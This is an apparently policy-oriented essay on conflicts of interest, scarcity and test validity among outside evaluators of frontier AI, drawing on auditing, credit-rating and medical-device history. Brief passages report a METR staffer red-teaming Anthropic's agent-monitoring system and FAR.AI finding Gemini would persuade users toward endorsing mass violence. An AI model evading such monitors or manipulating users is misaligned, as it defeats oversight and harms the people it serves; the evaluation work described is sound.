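The open letter on embedded evaluators came out on the same day as the Accenture announcement. Its first condition is that an evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer, and Accenture plainly does not meet it. Anthropic's direct payments are less clear-cut. The AI Evaluator Forum letter rules out payment that depends on the findings, which nobody has alleged here, but it also calls for funding that evaluators can count on after an unflattering report. A fixed five-year contract that Anthropic could not cancel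 might provide that, but neither company has announced one.

### METR's terms and funding

A month later Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained the choice in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that an independent evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. The post also lists Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture is large enough that it could probably survive without Anthropic, so it may pass a test of dependence but fail the letter's test of other business.

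Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic described its other evaluator partnerships as early-stage, with narrower rights.

| What the letter asks for | Accenture | METR |
|---|---|---|
| No other significant business | Promotes and jointly sells Claude services | Sells Anthropic nothing, but uses free tokens |
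| Editorial control | Narrower publication rights than METR's | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| Funding that would survive a harsh report | Anthropic pays directly | Donors pay |
| Access like a highly privileged employee's | Promised in September; narrower than METR's in October | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |

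METR comes much closer to the letter's conditions. It refuses company money and also cannot accept donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. Its funders include foundations such as the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute. It also earns a small income from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office.

The free tokens are harder to assess. METR admits they give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. It uses them for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them could disrupt work unrelated to its own models. Buying tokens at the normal price would solve this, but METR would need more donations.

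METR also has a mild self-review problem. It prototyped the idea that developers should scale their safeguards according to measured capabilities, and many developers have since adopted safety policies based on that idea. METR can still check whether a company follows such a policy, but it is less well placed to judge whether the approach works.

### METR's critics

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, which addresses concerns about fees but not about ties to investors or friends.

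The claim about investors spread widely in September through a long post by Kevin Bass, a Substack writer. Bass argued that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, holds Anthropic shares that help fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed the claim without checking it. Moskovitz replied that his foundation owns all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit from them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that his organisation had not received the shares. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears on METR's public list of supporters, which is incomplete.

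METR has a better documented link to Anthropic through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which METR acknowledges has recommended it for funding. The fund mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. So at least one source of METR's support has had a large stake in a company that METR evaluates.

Forbes put the upper limit of Moskovitz's donated holding at 0.8% of Anthropic, worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. If a critical report cut that valuation by 1%, a foundation with a holding of that size would lose about $77 million, more than the $71 million in new funding commitments that METR announced over six months.

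A donor's financial interest affects a report only if the donor can influence the evaluator or the evaluator tries to please the donor. Nobody has produced evidence of either at METR. Having many donors also helps protect METR's independence, because losing one would hurt it less than losing its only client would hurt a small consultancy. This protection is weaker if the donors know each other and have invested in the same companies.

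*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the ties of the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. It describes a network in which the same wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities pay for evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, one of the members, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ran the AI programme at a philanthropic fund. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would feel if BP and Shell had the same ties to the people inspecting them. The paper shows that these ties exist but not how much they matter, since a former OpenAI employee, for instance, may be unusually loyal to the company or unusually angry with it.

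METR asks itself whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if it published every detail of its staff's conflicts. This is close to the accountants' test of independence in appearance, and METR's friendships and shared offices with AI company staff make it hard to pass. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally count as conflicted. He thinks METR might have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic altogether if held to the same standard.

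METR's record is better than this suggests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. An evaluator trying to flatter its hosts would not have done that. But most companies are glad to learn about vulnerabilities they can fix, so a finding that Anthropic should delay a profitable model would be a much stronger test of METR's independence.

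### A shared view of the risks

Evaluators and developers may also agree too readily about which dangers matter. Many safety evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Its supporters often worry that AI could cause human extinction. Eastland writes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that these ties nearly made outside evaluation unacceptable to the Trump administration before it endorsed the idea in September. Sacks has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

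METR's critics accuse it of being too friendly with Anthropic, which would lead it to understate the danger of Anthropic's models, and of being too afraid of AI, which would lead it to overstate the danger. Both accusations could be true, but of different risks. An evaluator might be strict about models escaping human control and pay little attention to a chatbot's effect on lonely teenagers. Repeating the evaluator's tests could show that it had been too lenient or too harsh, but would not reveal a test that nobody had thought to run.

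Recusal can't fix this, because people can't set aside their worldview the way they can sell shares. The letter's second condition, several evaluators with different expertise who can publish their disagreements, is a more promising remedy. It works only if the evaluators really differ, and organisations that hire from the same circles and answer to the same donors may not.

### Enron and the ban on other services

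Financial auditing went through a fight over side business a generation ago. Enron disclosed that in 2000 it had paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. A committee of Enron's board later reported that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on transactions with partnerships that Enron used to hide losses and debts. As auditor, Andersen then had to judge accounting that it had helped to design. (Accenture had been Andersen's consulting arm, but separated from it in 2000.)

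Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which also created a public regulator for auditors. The Act bars the auditor of a public company from selling that company certain other services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations and internal audit. The auditor can still give tax advice if the board's audit committee approves. The ban applies client by client, so a firm can audit one company and sell consulting to that company's rival.

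A similar rule for AI would stop Accenture from evaluating Anthropic while promoting Claude, and stop Apollo Research from selling its monitoring software to a developer whose safeguards it assesses. But it could also reduce Apollo's software income, which could make Apollo less dependent on evaluation fees and so freer to offend a developer. The rule would do the least harm if it let evaluators sell to companies they don't evaluate, as Sarbanes-Oxley lets auditors do. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, though, and a firm that wants to evaluate all of them couldn't sell other services to any of them.

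### What consulting income does to audits

Research on accountants supports the ban less clearly than the Enron story does. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, and made larger discretionary adjustments to their profits. Both can be signs of a lenient auditor.

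Other researchers soon questioned the result. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, found that the link with adjusted profits depended on how they measured the adjustments, and found no significant link with meeting forecasts. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found that auditors of companies in financial trouble were no less likely to warn that the company might fail when they earned more from other services.

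*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) examined whether the fees companies paid their auditors for non-audit services were linked with later corrections to the companies' published accounts. Fees for designing information systems and for internal audit, two of the services that Congress had banned, had no significant link with corrections. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax work had to correct their accounts less often, perhaps because what the auditors learned from the tax work improved the audit. Fees for a loosely defined group of other services had some link with corrections.

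The tax result somewhat supports Anthropic's argument that Accenture's commercial experience will make it a better evaluator. But these studies compare companies that chose how much to buy from their auditors, and well-run companies may have bought different services from badly run ones. The studies also measure the average effect across many ordinary audits. A ban may be worth having for the rare client that is hiding a huge problem, even if consulting income makes no visible difference in other audits. None of the studies examined a firm whose consultants were selling the audited company's own product.

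### Shares, jobs and waiting periods

Shares are the easiest tie to deal with because they can be counted. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) adopts the usual remedy of barring anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating it. Apollo also charges a fee for its evaluations but refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This rule would not stop it from taking money from a fund that owns part of a developer.

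Recusal disrupts a small evaluator more than an accounting firm with thousands of staff. If two of METR's six people at Anthropic had to step aside, the team would lose a third of its members, and their replacements would need to understand Anthropic's systems. Accounting rules treat shares owned by an auditor's spouse much like the auditor's own. Many evaluators have friends or partners who work for AI developers, and developers pay staff partly in shares, so a similar rule for evaluators could exclude more people than a ban on personal holdings.

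Evaluators who hope to work for a developer have a reason to please it even before it pays them anything. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of American professors in related subjects, and adds that access to secret work may tempt experts even more than the money. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies, which reduces the temptation, but METR is a nonprofit and cannot offer shares.

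Brundage and colleagues call for waiting periods before people who leave a developer can audit it, and before people who leave an auditor can join a company they audited. Sarbanes-Oxley has a narrow version, which bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for the firm within the previous year. Developers may also want waiting periods, which Charnock and colleagues suggest as a way to stop embedded evaluators from taking trade secrets to a rival.

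After waiting a year to join an evaluator, someone from a developer's safety team would know little about the developer's current models, which is the knowledge the evaluator wants. A waiting period for evaluators who leave to join developers may also put good people off evaluation, because they would have to give up a year of much higher pay. An evaluator could pay departing staff during the wait, as banks often do, but that would need funding. A shorter wait that applied only to companies the person had evaluated would cost less and remove most of the temptation to favor a future employer.

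### When a developer buys into an evaluator

Recusal and waiting periods can't help if the developer owns the evaluator. In June 2025 Meta, which builds frontier models, paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Four months earlier, the US AI Safety Institute had authorised Scale to assess models. Evaluation was a small part of Scale's business and probably not why Meta invested. But a government that relies on a private evaluator can't assume its owners will stay the same.

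Meta's stake would create problems even if Scale never tested a Meta model. Rival developers would have to show their unreleased systems to a company that Meta half owned, and a harsh evaluation of a rival's system could help Meta. Illinois's ban on financial interests would apparently stop Scale from auditing Meta but not OpenAI. The EU's rule for notified bodies would cover both audits because it extends to competitors.

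### Public registers

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it doesn't disqualify any evaluators, which matters in a small field. Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks, publishes a list of its clients. The list includes model evaluations for xAI in 2025, a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024 and a software benchmark for METR.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems. The contract kept Epoch from revealing OpenAI's involvement until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model's score in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. Epoch admitted in January 2025 that it should have pressed harder for the right to tell them.

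A public register would be most useful if evaluators had to fill it in before a contract began and update it when something changed. It could list fees, free tokens, other business, large donors and their known stakes in developers, and the previous employers of senior staff. Journalists and regulators would not have to piece the ties together from websites and tax filings, as Bak-Coleman did. Some donors would object to losing their privacy, and a few might stop giving. A register also wouldn't remove any conflicts, so a regulator that found a serious one would still need another evaluator to use instead.

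## Few evaluators and buyers who must buy

A regulator can replace an evaluator that has a serious conflict of interest only if another can do the work, and very few evaluators can test frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time on testing frontier AI. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and about 30 in spring 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. CNBC reported in October 2026 that METR had fewer than 50.

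| Evaluator | Speciality | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Autonomous agents and loss of control | Under 50 full-time (October 2026) | About $71 million in commitments over six months |
| Vals AI | Professional tasks such as law and finance | About 30, up from 8 at the start of 2026 | $40 million funding round in August 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Deception and hidden goals | About 15 to 20 (January 2026) | Fees and investors |
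| UK AI Security Institute | Government testing of several severe risks | Over 100 technical staff (January 2026) | £66 million a year |

Counting these organisations together overstates the choice a developer has. Apollo can't easily stand in for SecureBio on a virology test, and Vals AI's legal benchmarks reveal little about whether a model would deceive its developer. In some specialities a developer may have only two or three organisations to choose from, one of them a government institute. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, also finds that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Such a shortage would give its members an excuse for skipping outside tests, but the staff figures support the finding.

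Money is no longer the main limit, at least for METR. Donors gave it $13.6 million in 2024, far less than the $71 million it raised in six months of 2026. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, blamed its slow hiring on a lack of talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR was then advertising salaries of up to $503,000. The $71 million would pay about 140 people $500,000 each for a year, nearly three times METR's whole staff, though METR has other costs and may spread the money over several years.

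Most people with the right skills work for developers. Fathom's chief executive argues in a co-written opinion piece for Fortune (2026) that the FRONTIER Act would turn verification into its own field and draw in engineers, cybersecurity researchers and auditors. That may happen in time, but the first recruits would mostly have to come from the developers, and would still own shares in those companies and have friends there.

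There are also few buyers. Six companies signed the White House Accord. Illinois's law doesn't name the companies it covers, but few meet both its computing and revenue thresholds. Amazon and Microsoft might qualify alongside most of the six, so a reasonable guess is that the law covers five to ten companies.

Demand can still grow quickly. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Their laws would largely cover the same companies, so evaluators would get many more audits but hardly any new clients. Embedded evaluation also takes many people. METR's team at Anthropic has six people, NDTV reported. A team of that size at each of the six signatories would require 36 people, and METR lists 25 technical staff besides its leaders.

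### The queue for medical devices

A European Union law on medical devices has already demanded more inspections than inspectors could carry out. The Medical Device Regulation, which began to apply in May 2021, set stricter rules for devices such as pacemakers and hip implants and made the notified bodies that check these devices apply for a new designation. Certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024.

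When the European Commission proposed more time in January 2023, it reported that only 36 notified bodies had the new designation and that authorities were still processing applications from 26 others. By October 2022 manufacturers had applied for 8,120 certificates, and notified bodies had issued 1,990. At that rate they expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, when more than 20,000 old certificates would have expired.

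The EU extended its deadlines because hospitals would otherwise have lost devices they relied on. A 2023 amendment let manufacturers keep selling many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk, if they met conditions such as applying to a notified body by May 2024. Patients therefore had to wait years longer for the full protection of the stricter rules.

Frontier AI won't have thousands of applicants, so delays are more likely to occur when several developers need the same few specialists in the same month. But the medical case shows that approving the inspectors can also cause delay, and California's plan and the FRONTIER Act both provide for designating or licensing evaluators. The two markets also overlap, because makers of medical devices that contain AI will often need a notified body from the same pool for the AI Act's checks.

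An AI model can be out of date within months, while a medical device may stay on the market for a decade, so AI developers will be much less willing than device makers to wait in a queue for testing. They will push for quick tests or for permission to release without testing. Under the EU's code of practice, a company may already go ahead without a qualified evaluator if it can't find one.

### What scarcity does to the work

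Evaluators already have little time to test models. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Several often share one connection to the model with capped usage, so they can't run large tests in time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. NPR also reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days with an earlier Astra model from OpenAI, got four, and reduced the scope of its assessment.

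A larger workforce wouldn't fix all of this. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators get short windows and limited access because developers let them in voluntarily. A developer could still limit a test to four days, however many evaluators there were. A law could set a minimum period, but if evaluators were scarce, they would have to turn clients away or send fewer people to each job.

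Fees would probably rise as well. A frontier developer can easily afford this, and higher fees would help evaluators compete for staff. They would also raise R, the future income an evaluator risks by offending a client.

A shortage of evaluators can also protect their independence, because a developer with nowhere else to go can't credibly threaten to leave. In the earlier invented example, cutting p, the added chance of losing the client, from 0.4 to 0.1 made a harsh report cheaper than a softened one, with an average cost of $1 million instead of $1.5 million. But a regulator that depends on the same evaluator may not dare to revoke its licence. If the evaluator knows this and expects exposure to cost it only $10 million instead of $30 million, softening the report costs $0.5 million on average and is again the cheaper choice.

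Prosecutors faced a similar problem with accounting firms. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 had left four firms able to audit most of the world's largest companies. In 2005 one of them, KPMG, admitted to fraud over tax shelters it had sold to wealthy clients. The US Department of Justice charged the firm but agreed to drop the case if KPMG paid $456 million and met other conditions. Many observers thought prosecutors were reluctant to risk reducing the four firms to three. An AI regulator with two licensed evaluators for biological risk would find it even harder to punish one of them.

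### Six clients are too few

Auditing codes treat heavy reliance on one client as a threat to independence, and Brundage and colleagues put the usual warning threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If an evaluator has n clients that all pay the same amount, each provides 1/n of its fees.

| Equal clients | Share of fees from each | At or below 15%? | At or below 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | No | No |
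| 6 | 16.7% | No | No |
| 7 | 14.3% | Yes | No |
| 10 | 10% | Yes | Yes, exactly |

An evaluator that worked only for the six signatories of the White House Accord could not meet either limit, even if it won all of them as clients. At least one client would provide 16.7% or more of the evaluator's fees, and unequal fees would make the largest share higher still.

More evaluators would make each one more dependent on each of its clients. If three evaluators split the six developers evenly and had no other income, each would have two clients and get half its fees from each. A regulator that wants both a choice of evaluators and low dependence on clients therefore needs evaluators with other sources of income.

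Suppose each of the six developers pays an evaluator $5 million a year, or $30 million in total. To keep each client to 15% of its revenue, the evaluator needs $3.3 million from elsewhere; to keep each to 10%, it needs $20 million. If one developer pays $10 million and the other five pay $4 million each, the evaluator needs about $37 million from elsewhere to meet the 15% limit and $70 million to meet the 10% limit.

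Some of that money could come from banks, hospitals and governments that want to check AI products before buying them. Vals AI's work on legal and financial tasks suits this market much better than Apollo's research on hidden goals, because a bank has a direct interest in whether a model can read a contract. A specialist in catastrophic risk may have few customers besides developers and governments.

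Large consulting firms pass the test easily. If Anthropic's entire $1 billion for evaluation went to Accenture over five years, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. The share could be far higher for Faculty, the much smaller Accenture business that leads the evaluation. A sensible rule would measure dependence for both the unit that does the work and the whole firm, and would include the firm's other business with the client. Accenture as a whole would still pass, so the test can't replace a rule against evaluators selling a client's products.

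Regulators could also set a higher limit, which Brundage and colleagues suggest frontier AI may need because it has so few companies. A limit of 20% would let an evaluator earn all its income from five equal clients, but it would not reduce the pressure that the lower limits are meant to control.

Under the IESBA code for accountants, a firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from one listed company for two years running must tell the company's board and consider having an outside accountant review the audit. After five years it must normally resign, but it may stay on if there is a compelling reason in the public interest, such as the lack of another firm able to do the work. AI regulators could copy the outside review straight away. They should be more careful with the exception for a lack of other firms, because it might apply to almost every frontier evaluator.

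Donations spare METR this problem, and public money collected from developers under a fixed rule could do the same for other evaluators.

### When a third rating agency arrived

When evaluators are scarce, letting more firms into the market would shorten queues and make it easier to revoke a bad evaluator's licence. But it would also give developers more chances to shop for a lenient evaluator, and two studies of older industries suggest that this danger is real.

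Moody's and S&P long dominated American credit rating. Fitch, a smaller agency, grew through mergers from the late 1990s, and its share of corporate ratings rose from roughly a tenth to about a third within a decade. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave from the mid-1990s to 2006 in industries where Fitch had become a serious rival with those they gave in industries where it had not.

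The two older agencies gave ratings a fraction of a step higher where Fitch's share was higher. Their ratings also corresponded less closely to the interest rates that investors demanded and became worse at predicting which companies would default. The loss of predictive power is the most worrying result, because higher ratings alone could mean that companies had become safer.

However, Fitch did not choose its industries at random. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) reexamined the evidence and concluded that differences between industries explained the link between Fitch's share and higher ratings. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise came from competition.

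*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Drivers needed a pass to keep their cars on the road, and they chose the garage. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. These garages were also more likely to lose the customers they failed, which suggests that drivers who could easily go elsewhere were pushing garages towards leniency.

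The state limited what garages could charge, so they couldn't compete freely on price. Bennett and colleagues argue that leniency became another way to attract customers, and they found that new garages used it to enter the market. If scarce AI evaluators become expensive, regulators should consider this before capping fees, because a cap could leave evaluators competing mainly on how easy they are to satisfy.

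Drivers and AI developers are very different customers. A garage tests thousands of cars and can lose one driver without noticing, while an evaluator that loses one developer might lose a sixth of its income. But a disaster involving an approved model would bring intense scrutiny, whereas a false pass for a single car does little harm and seldom attracts attention. The study is therefore good evidence of the direction of the pressure, but it can't show how strong the pressure would be in AI.

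### When competition makes checks stricter

A.M. Best had dominated ratings of American insurers before S&P entered the market. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information Effect of Entry into Credit Ratings Market*, found that S&P required more financial strength than A.M. Best for a similar rating. The insurers that sought a second rating from S&P tended to be stronger than others with the same A.M. Best rating. They stood to gain from the stricter standard because a good rating under it set them apart from weaker rivals.

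An AI developer with unusually good safeguards might hire a strict newcomer for the same reason. This depends on customers or insurers noticing and caring whether an evaluator is strict. A developer with poor safeguards would still choose an easy evaluator, so a regulator that accepted both kinds would get stricter checks mainly at the companies that needed them least.

Competition would help more if someone who wanted accurate results chose the evaluator. A government department buying AI for hospitals, for instance, could invite bids from several evaluators and compare their past findings with what later went wrong. It would need to judge them on accuracy as well as price. Evaluators would then have a reason to find faults that their rivals had missed.

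### Who writes the entry rules

An industry's established firms often help write its rules because they know the work best, which can give them an advantage over newcomers. American credit rating agencies gained official status partly by showing that investors already used their ratings widely. Without that status, a new agency struggled to attract enough customers to qualify for it.

AI regulators could easily create a similar problem. Suppose a regulator required licence applicants to show their competence through three years' experience of testing unreleased frontier models. Developers decide who tests their unreleased models, so they would also decide who could get a licence. A practical examination on older models, whose faults the regulator already knew, would test competence without giving developers that power.

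Evaluators have their own interests in the rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members included METR, SecureBio and Transluce, wrote AEF-1. If a regulator made AEF-1 a licence condition, those members would have a head start. That wouldn't make the standard bad. Its conditions on access and disclosure mostly restrain developers, and a newcomer could adopt them without much expense. A rule that required a large permanent staff or expensive insurance would protect the established firms much more.

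*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. A shared body could pay for better tests than any single evaluator can afford. But if it supplied the only recognised test, outside evaluators would lose much of their market, and the three companies could choose standards that their own models already met.

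Anthropic and OpenAI also backed California's two laws on evaluators, and Fathom helped draft the part of the FRONTIER Act that would create licensed evaluators. When a regulated company supports a rule, legislators have a reason to ask evaluators who weren't involved in writing it what burdens it would place on them. The company's support doesn't prove that the rule is weak, since a company may want its rivals held to standards it already follows.

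### Costs of entry and lock-in

A new evaluator has to spend heavily before its first contract. It needs secure systems, because access to unreleased models and confidential reports makes it a target. METR had two notable security incidents in early 2026, including the theft of a key for using public AI models, and brought in security consultants. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information (METR 2026). If security cost $3 million a year, an evaluator with one client would have to recover all of it from that client, while an evaluator with six could charge each $500,000.

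The tests can also be expensive. EquiStamp, a private evaluator, was asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, one that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against governments such as Russia's and North Korea's. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would stop being useful as a test once somebody published or fixed it.

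An evaluator that has already built a good private test has an advantage, and secrecy strengthens it because hiding the questions from developers also stops rivals from repeating the test. A developer that has promised to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain score on one firm's test can't easily change firms, because the new firm's scores would not be comparable and the developer would have to set a new threshold.

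Official endorsement could tie developers even more closely to one supplier. Scale AI, for example, helped the US AI Safety Institute write tests that Scale was then to run for developers. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* presented this as a saving for government, which would not have to build its own testing facilities. The arrangement was voluntary, but if testing were mandatory, a firm that helped write the required test and also sold it would have a large advantage over competitors who had to learn it from scratch.

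### Making room for more evaluators

Open methods are the simplest remedy for lock-in. A regulator could require licensed evaluators to publish how they build and score a test, along with a few sample questions, and keep only the live questions secret. Another evaluator could then write fresh questions of the same kind. The regulator could also pay for a test and license several firms to run it.

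*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a post on an online forum, similarly proposes that developers hand the tests they now keep to themselves to outside organisations, which would run them on a wider range of models without revealing the questions. These organisations would not depend on any single funder, and AI companies would hold no seats on their boards. The plan would make scores easier to compare, but developers would still have designed the tests, so it would suit routine measurement better than a search for risks they had overlooked.

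If several governments recognised one another's evaluations, a developer would not need a separate test in each country, which would save scarce experts much repeated work. But developers might then get their evaluation wherever the licence rules were weakest. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on minimum conditions for access, independence and reporting, and by keeping the right to reject reports that did not meet them.

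Supporting new evaluators takes money and training. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, who already have many of the technical skills, and letting people without full accreditation do limited technical work on an audit. Large professional firms could supply security and management while specialists ran the tests. A shared secure testing site, open to any qualified evaluator, would save new evaluators one of their largest fixed costs.

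Small grants can help as well. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, gave $500,000 to the nonprofit FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research to test whether AI models manipulate people. FAR.AI, which is much smaller than Google, had earlier found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused when asked to do so directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company cut Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This account comes from a funder praising its own grantee.

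Regulators also need to know how much work evaluators can handle before they set a deadline. Brundage and colleagues recommend public reports at least every quarter on the field's total capacity, its growth and the quality of its audits, including whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. The reports would have to show how many qualified people are free in each speciality, and when, because a simple count of organisations could include ten firms that test only coding ability, which wouldn't help a regulator worried about biology.

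A government could then delay a duty only in the speciality that lacked evaluators and enforce the other duties on time. It would have to watch for developers that created the shortage by hiring evaluators' staff or offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. Staggering deadlines would also help. Illinois's audit duty begins on the same day in January 2028 for every developer already covered, and spreading the first audits across that year would let the same few teams do more of them properly.

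## Whether the tests measure what the rules need

More evaluators would help little if their tests measured the wrong thing. An evaluator with no ties to any developer can run a poor test carefully and still pass a dangerous model. Poor tests also make it easier for an evaluator with a conflict of interest to hide its bias. If two accepted methods give different results, it can choose the one its client prefers, and nobody can prove why it did so.

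### From a legal phrase to a score

Nobody can directly measure the "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in the July text of the FRONTIER Act. An evaluator has to get from the phrase to a number through a chain of inferences. The table uses an invented test for the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

| Inference | What the evaluator assumes | How it can go wrong |
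|---|---|---|
| Risk to capability | The danger depends on how much expert help the model can give in virology | The attacker may need a laboratory more than advice, or may use an ability that nobody tested |
| Capability to task | A model that could give such help would do well on 200 laboratory questions | Answering questions differs from guiding a beginner through months of work |
| Task to score | The share of answers marked correct shows how well the model does the task | The marking may reward lucky guesses, or the instructions may confuse the model |
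| Score to threshold | Below 40%, the existing safeguards are enough | Somebody chose 40%, perhaps without evidence that it matches a real level of danger |

Doubt accumulates with each inference in the chain. An evaluator who is 90% sure of each of four inferences, given that the earlier ones hold, can be only about 66% sure of the conclusion (0.9⁴).

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes how developers' safety policies often tie safeguards or limits on release to results on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. A law that enforces such a policy makes the developer's threshold legally binding, however the developer chose it.

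In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81% tested only for kinds of harm the designers had defined beforehand, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, which can count trivial and disastrous failures the same. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. They also warn that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does.

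### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined construct validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. Two benchmarks that measure bias should rank the models in a similar order, and a bias benchmark should agree less with one that measures reasoning.

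Benchmarks for the same safety property often agreed only weakly. Some pairs were negatively correlated, so models that looked safer on one benchmark tended to look less safe on the other. A benchmark's scoring method predicted its agreement with other benchmarks better than the property it was supposed to measure did.

BBQ, a popular test of bias, may also measure reasoning ability. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that developers report for a new commercial model.

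A word like "bias" may cover several different things, so weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that any of them is bad. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests and benchmarks for refusing harmless ones gave clearly opposite rankings, as intended. But a law that required only "a test for bias" would let a developer choose among benchmarks that disagree and report the one on which its model did best.

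*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. According to the summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of what they measured or none, and for slightly under half, the articles gave no argument or evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

### Fit to real use

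A test can measure the right property and still poorly predict what happens after release. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make the request in question. They tried this on Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, which had refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. The refusal rates differed by only 2.7 percentage points, but hateful requests were almost three times as common in a collection of real conversations, so the estimated failures per million queries were about 70 for hate and about 10 for self-harm.

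This adjustment works well for common harms but much less well for biological weapons, because almost everyone who asks about viruses is harmless, and the rare person who isn't may rephrase a refused request a hundred times.

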